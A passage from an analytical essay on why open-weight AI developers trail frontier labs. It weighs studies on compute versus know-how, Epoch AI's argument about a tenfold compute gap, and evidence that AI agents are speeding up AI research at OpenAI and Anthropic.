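Explaining the lag also requires comparing OpenAI with major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, rather than with small developers. Dividing OpenAI's factor by DeepSeek's gives an advantage of about 4.6, close to the fourfold gap that Liang Wenfeng guessed in 2024 between the best Chinese developers and the world's leaders. OpenAI's advantage over Alibaba is only about 1.5. But if the regression includes only the larger models of the major developers, OpenAI's advantage is 4.2 over DeepSeek and 24 over Alibaba. The Alibaba estimate depends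 too much on the sample to show whether OpenAI's methods are much better than Alibaba's.

### Three different results about compute

The study measures the importance of compute in several ways. One is the share of the variation in scores that each cause explains. When causes overlap, the credit each one gets depends on which enters the calculation first, as with the list of changes in DAPO, so Mertens and colleagues averaged over every possible order. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 34%, depending on the sample, and 32 to 47% is specific to individual models.

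That last share is surprisingly large. After allowing for compute and release date, a major developer's models differ 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A company's general know-how can't explain why one of its own models is so much better than another. Some of the spread comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming will do worse on a broad academic test. The rest may arise because even good teams often can't predict how well a training recipe will work, or because one team in a company lacks knowledge that another has gained.

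The best score in the data rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute rose about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. So either GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards or the researchers overestimated its compute.

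The 80 to 90% figure comes from a third calculation, which divides a single top model's score into shares. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the baseline model, and the published ones match the regression if the baseline is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of what GPT-3 used. A model trained with so little compute would get almost nothing right, so compute accounts for most of the difference between its score and GPT-4.5's.

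An open-weight follower starts much closer to the frontier. Suppose it has a tenth of OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI's methods really are 4.6 times as efficient. The difference in compute then contributes 0.79 to the gap in log-odds and the difference in methods contributes 0.52, so methods account for 40% of the gap. That share is only as reliable as the 4.6 estimate, but it shows that know-how could explain a large part of the lag even if compute explains nearly all of the progress since the first tiny models.

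Private methods clearly help reduce the compute that models need. During the study, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the decline among the major developers. However, the most efficient model at the end was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which was made from a larger model, so here too some of the saving is compute that NVIDIA had already spent on the larger model.

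The results were similar on a test of hard mathematics problems, though private advantages mattered somewhat more. The gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models was also wider, at 186-fold. This fits with followers doing especially well in mathematics, where a developer can gain a lot by training for the test.

### Problems with the compute estimates

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Closed labs disclose neither number, so for 16 models the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. With so few models per lab, an error in the estimates carries over almost fully to the lab's result. If the estimates for OpenAI were ten times too high, its compute factor would be too low by about a factor of ten.

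The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without those 16 models and found that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. But they overcount the compute for DeepSeek-V3, the top model once those 16 are removed. They give it 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula yields for all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are used for any one token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. In their calculation, compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and shared progress adds 0.7. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, compute adds only about 0.5. Recounting compute for every mixture-of-experts model would change the coefficients too, but for now this check gives little support to the main conclusion.

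The same mistake makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, so its factor of 2.3 is probably too low, and OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage over DeepSeek may be too high. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, but if it is, its estimate could have a similar problem.

The study also has fewer than 809 independent observations. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. The study assigns each adapted version its base model's compute, so many of the differences it measures come from how someone modified a finished model, which is a different skill from pretraining one.

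A deeper problem is that using a lot of compute well is itself a form of know-how. The formula counts only the calculation that went into the finished model. A team that used half of its chips' theoretical capacity, instead of the quarter that Meta managed with OPT-175B, could train on twice as many tokens for the same money, and the regression would attribute the improvement to compute. The same would happen if a team could keep a run ten times larger from failing. The data also leave out experiments, so the regression doesn't measure a lab's skill at avoiding thousands of failed ones.

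The study is also designed to detect lasting advantages, but a short one would be enough to explain the lag. Suppose OpenAI finds a better method and keeps it secret for four months before everyone else works it out. Much of the benefit would appear as shared progress, because the followers' models might come out in the same nine-month period. The rest would mostly look like a peculiarity of one OpenAI model. OpenAI could repeat this with a new method every four months and stay ahead permanently without having a large developer effect.

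Finally, the data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers couldn't measure the compute such models use while answering. When they included those models, compute was still the largest factor, but progress at the frontier depended on it less. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, and a formula based on the number of tokens in a dataset misses most of the compute it uses. The study is good evidence that compute drove the progress of ordinary language models up to early 2025, but much weaker evidence about what keeps the leaders ahead now.

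### Epoch AI's argument about a tenfold gap

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 using a different approach. Its essay considers three ways companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up for the shortfall: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. If everyone adopts a method that doubles efficiency, for example, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

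A company with less compute has to be frugal, which encourages invention, and its smaller training runs make risky ideas less expensive to try. But the leaders can test more ideas, and some methods save more compute the larger the model is. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, though it concedes that this doesn't prove they needed so much compute to do it. Followers have good ideas too, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's QK-Clip, but both companies published theirs, so the leaders could use them too.

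Copying is often quick but incomplete. The academic team that imitated AlphaFold 2 in seven months used perhaps half the compute and scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, secrecy can't be the whole reason that open-weight developers took 8.5 months, since OpenAI had presumably kept the details from Anthropic as well. Anthropic's advantage would have been more chips, a more experienced team, or both. The two periods aren't quite comparable, though, because a working experiment requires much less than a finished model.

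To estimate spillovers, Epoch AI cites an economic study that found a firm's market value rose 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research. That effect seems far too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute, but market value is a poor measure of how much a firm has learned, because a firm can learn a great deal from a rival's research and still lose customers to that rival.

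Epoch AI gives the most weight to training on the leaders' outputs. It notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Imitators may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a leader can withhold its best models. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that this approach shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

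The size of the lag gives a rough check on that guess. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold every year (an invented rate). A developer four months behind then has an effective disadvantage of

10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

If a follower has only a tenth of the leaders' compute, it must have made up a factor of nearly five in other ways, or even more if growth was slower. These assumptions leave little room for a large disadvantage in know-how, unless training on the leaders' outputs is hiding it.

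The tenfold figure is a weak point because it comes from the total compute spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and some of Anthropic's chips were serving customers. The gap in compute for research and training may be smaller, and it is probably different for Alibaba or DeepSeek. Epoch AI also focuses mainly on whether a follower can catch up. Its argument explains why there is a lag better than why the lag is four months rather than two or eight.

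### AI systems in place of scarce engineers

If experienced engineers are scarce, followers could use AI systems to do some of the engineers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

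*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a second OpenAI report, from November, in which these agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

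Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. Watching a run was one of the main jobs of the engineers who kept OPT-175B going, so an agent that can do most of it would be very useful to a team attempting its first large run. It wouldn't replace the engineers, because if a run needed one check an hour, the agent would get about five a day wrong and someone would have to catch those errors.

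*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a more direct test. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking researchers how much AI helps them. The study was only a pilot, and because everyone had an AI model, it measures the gain from a newer model rather than from having AI at all. Anthropic sells access to both models, so a gain of this kind isn't limited to its own staff.

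Agents are weaker at deciding what is worth doing than at engineering. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original benchmark, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A program's speed can be measured in minutes, but a choice about the data mixture for a full-sized run may take months to prove right or wrong. So agents are likely to supply followers with engineering skill before research judgement.

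That order may not hold for long. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. But long benchmark tasks can be much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with the length implied by METR's benchmark trend. The benchmark estimate is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

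### Who gets the best agents

The largest measured benefit so far is at Anthropic, a leading lab. METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026 and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because of help from AI. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and other changes at Anthropic could have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's released models and becomes clear only when its internal ones are included. Outsiders who judge leading labs by their public models could therefore underestimate the labs' progress and the quality of their research tools.

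Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful, to protect details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is some of the clearest evidence that a frontier lab believes its unpublished knowledge would help its rivals. Anthropic could be wrong, and a company has little to lose by being too cautious, but unlike METR's critics, its staff know the material.

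Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce such a result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, assumes that progress in methods depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

rate of progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

Better methods are only one source of better models, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. With the same amount of compute, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but such self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted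 that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

The same formula can show how agents would affect a follower. Suppose a follower has as many researchers as a leader but a tenth of the compute for experiments. Its methods improve at √0.1, or 32%, of the leader's rate. If only the follower had agents that multiplied its labour by ten, it would match the leader's rate, since √(10 × 0.1) is 1. If both had them, the follower would stay at 32%, and if only the leader had them, it would fall to 10%. Agents therefore help to close the gap only if followers benefit from them more than leaders do. These figures cover only what a company discovers for itself, and a follower can also copy.

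Researchers at frontier labs may not always have better AI help than outsiders. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models are better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, an outsider who pays for Anthropic's models could get more help than a researcher at OpenAI. A lab may also spread its know-how through the agents it sells. If it trains them on records of its engineers diagnosing failed runs, customers get some of that skill without hiring the engineers. It is not publicly known whether labs do this, and they would have an obvious reason to leave such records out of models that competitors can use.

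Agents are also expensive. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at customer prices. A follower with 270 researchers and engineers, about as many as DeepSeek credited on V4, would pay around $650,000 a day for the same amount of help per person. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower because it runs the models on its own chips. As agents take over more of the work, companies can increasingly buy skill by spending more on compute, which favours those that already have the most compute.

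A follower that can't afford this, or that a frontier lab refuses to serve, can do its research with open-weight agents instead. Those agents are about three or four months behind the best public models, and further behind the models that frontier labs keep for their own staff.
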